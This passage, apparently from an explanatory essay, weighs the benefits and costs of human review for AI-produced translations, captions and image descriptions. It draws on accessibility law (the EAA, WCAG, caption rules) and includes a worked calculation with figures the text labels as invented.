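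Patients may not benefit much from the rule if clinicians ignore it and keep using unapproved tools. A patient can't tell from a sheet whether a translator has reviewed it. A line with the reviewer's name and the date would at least show her whether anyone had.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to products and services such as e-books, online shops and consumer banking. It requires accessible alternatives to pictures and other non-text content, but does not require a human to review them. National authorities enforce it, and consumers can take action under national law.

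Many accessibility laws rely on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard. It requires most pictures to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". A false description fails this test, but software that checks websites can usually detect only whether text is present. Raees and colleagues cite a study of about 20,000 research articles in which only 8.5% passed an automated check for image descriptions. Manual inspection in the same study showed that even a pass didn't guarantee a meaningful description.

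None of these rules requires anyone to check what an app tells a blind person about her own photo of a medicine label. The television rules don't cover it, the health-care rule applies to providers, and the web guidelines concern pictures that someone else has published.

### When review delays or removes access

Mandatory review can make access worse if there aren't enough reviewers. Suppose 1,000 patients who can't read English go home from hospital. If they receive only English instructions, 100 make a dangerous mistake. With an unreviewed translation 50 do, and with a reviewed one 20 do. (These numbers are invented.) If a hospital reviews a share s of the sheets in time and hands out English for the rest, the number of dangerous mistakes is

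20s + 100(1 − s)

This is below 50 only if s is more than 62.5%. A hospital that can review only half of its sheets would do better to hand out unreviewed translations than to withhold them. But if AI translated a language so badly that an unreviewed translation were as dangerous as a sheet in English, every reviewed sheet would help.

Holding live captions back for a reviewer would also lengthen the delays that many viewers already dislike. Ofcom accepts a longer delay for some programmes, such as news and emergency announcements, where accuracy may matter more.

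Cost can also reduce access. US channels with annual revenue below $3 million don't have to pay for captions, and no provider has to spend more than 2% of a channel's revenue on them. Ofcom would consider exempting a streaming service if the cost of meeting the quotas might lead it to withdraw programmes. These exemptions are based on the cost of providing captions, which a review requirement would increase.

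Hospitals can reduce the delay without giving up review. A translator can approve standard instructions in advance, leaving only the patient's own details to check before she goes home. An interpreter can explain the most important points in person or by video. The regulation doesn't say that the review must come before the patient gets the sheet. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the health department, says the review must happen "as soon as practicable". If a hospital hands out an unreviewed sheet, it should clearly mark the sheet as unreviewed and call the patient, with an interpreter, if the translator finds a serious error. Although a call the next morning would be too late for the first tablet, it could still stop her from taking the second.

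The same approach could work for an app. It can describe a tin of soup immediately, and the company can check a sample of such answers later. When someone asks about a dose, the app could offer to connect her to a pharmacist or a trained volunteer who can see the label. She would have to wait a little longer and show her medicine to a stranger, so the choice should be hers, but the app should tell her that nobody has checked its answer.
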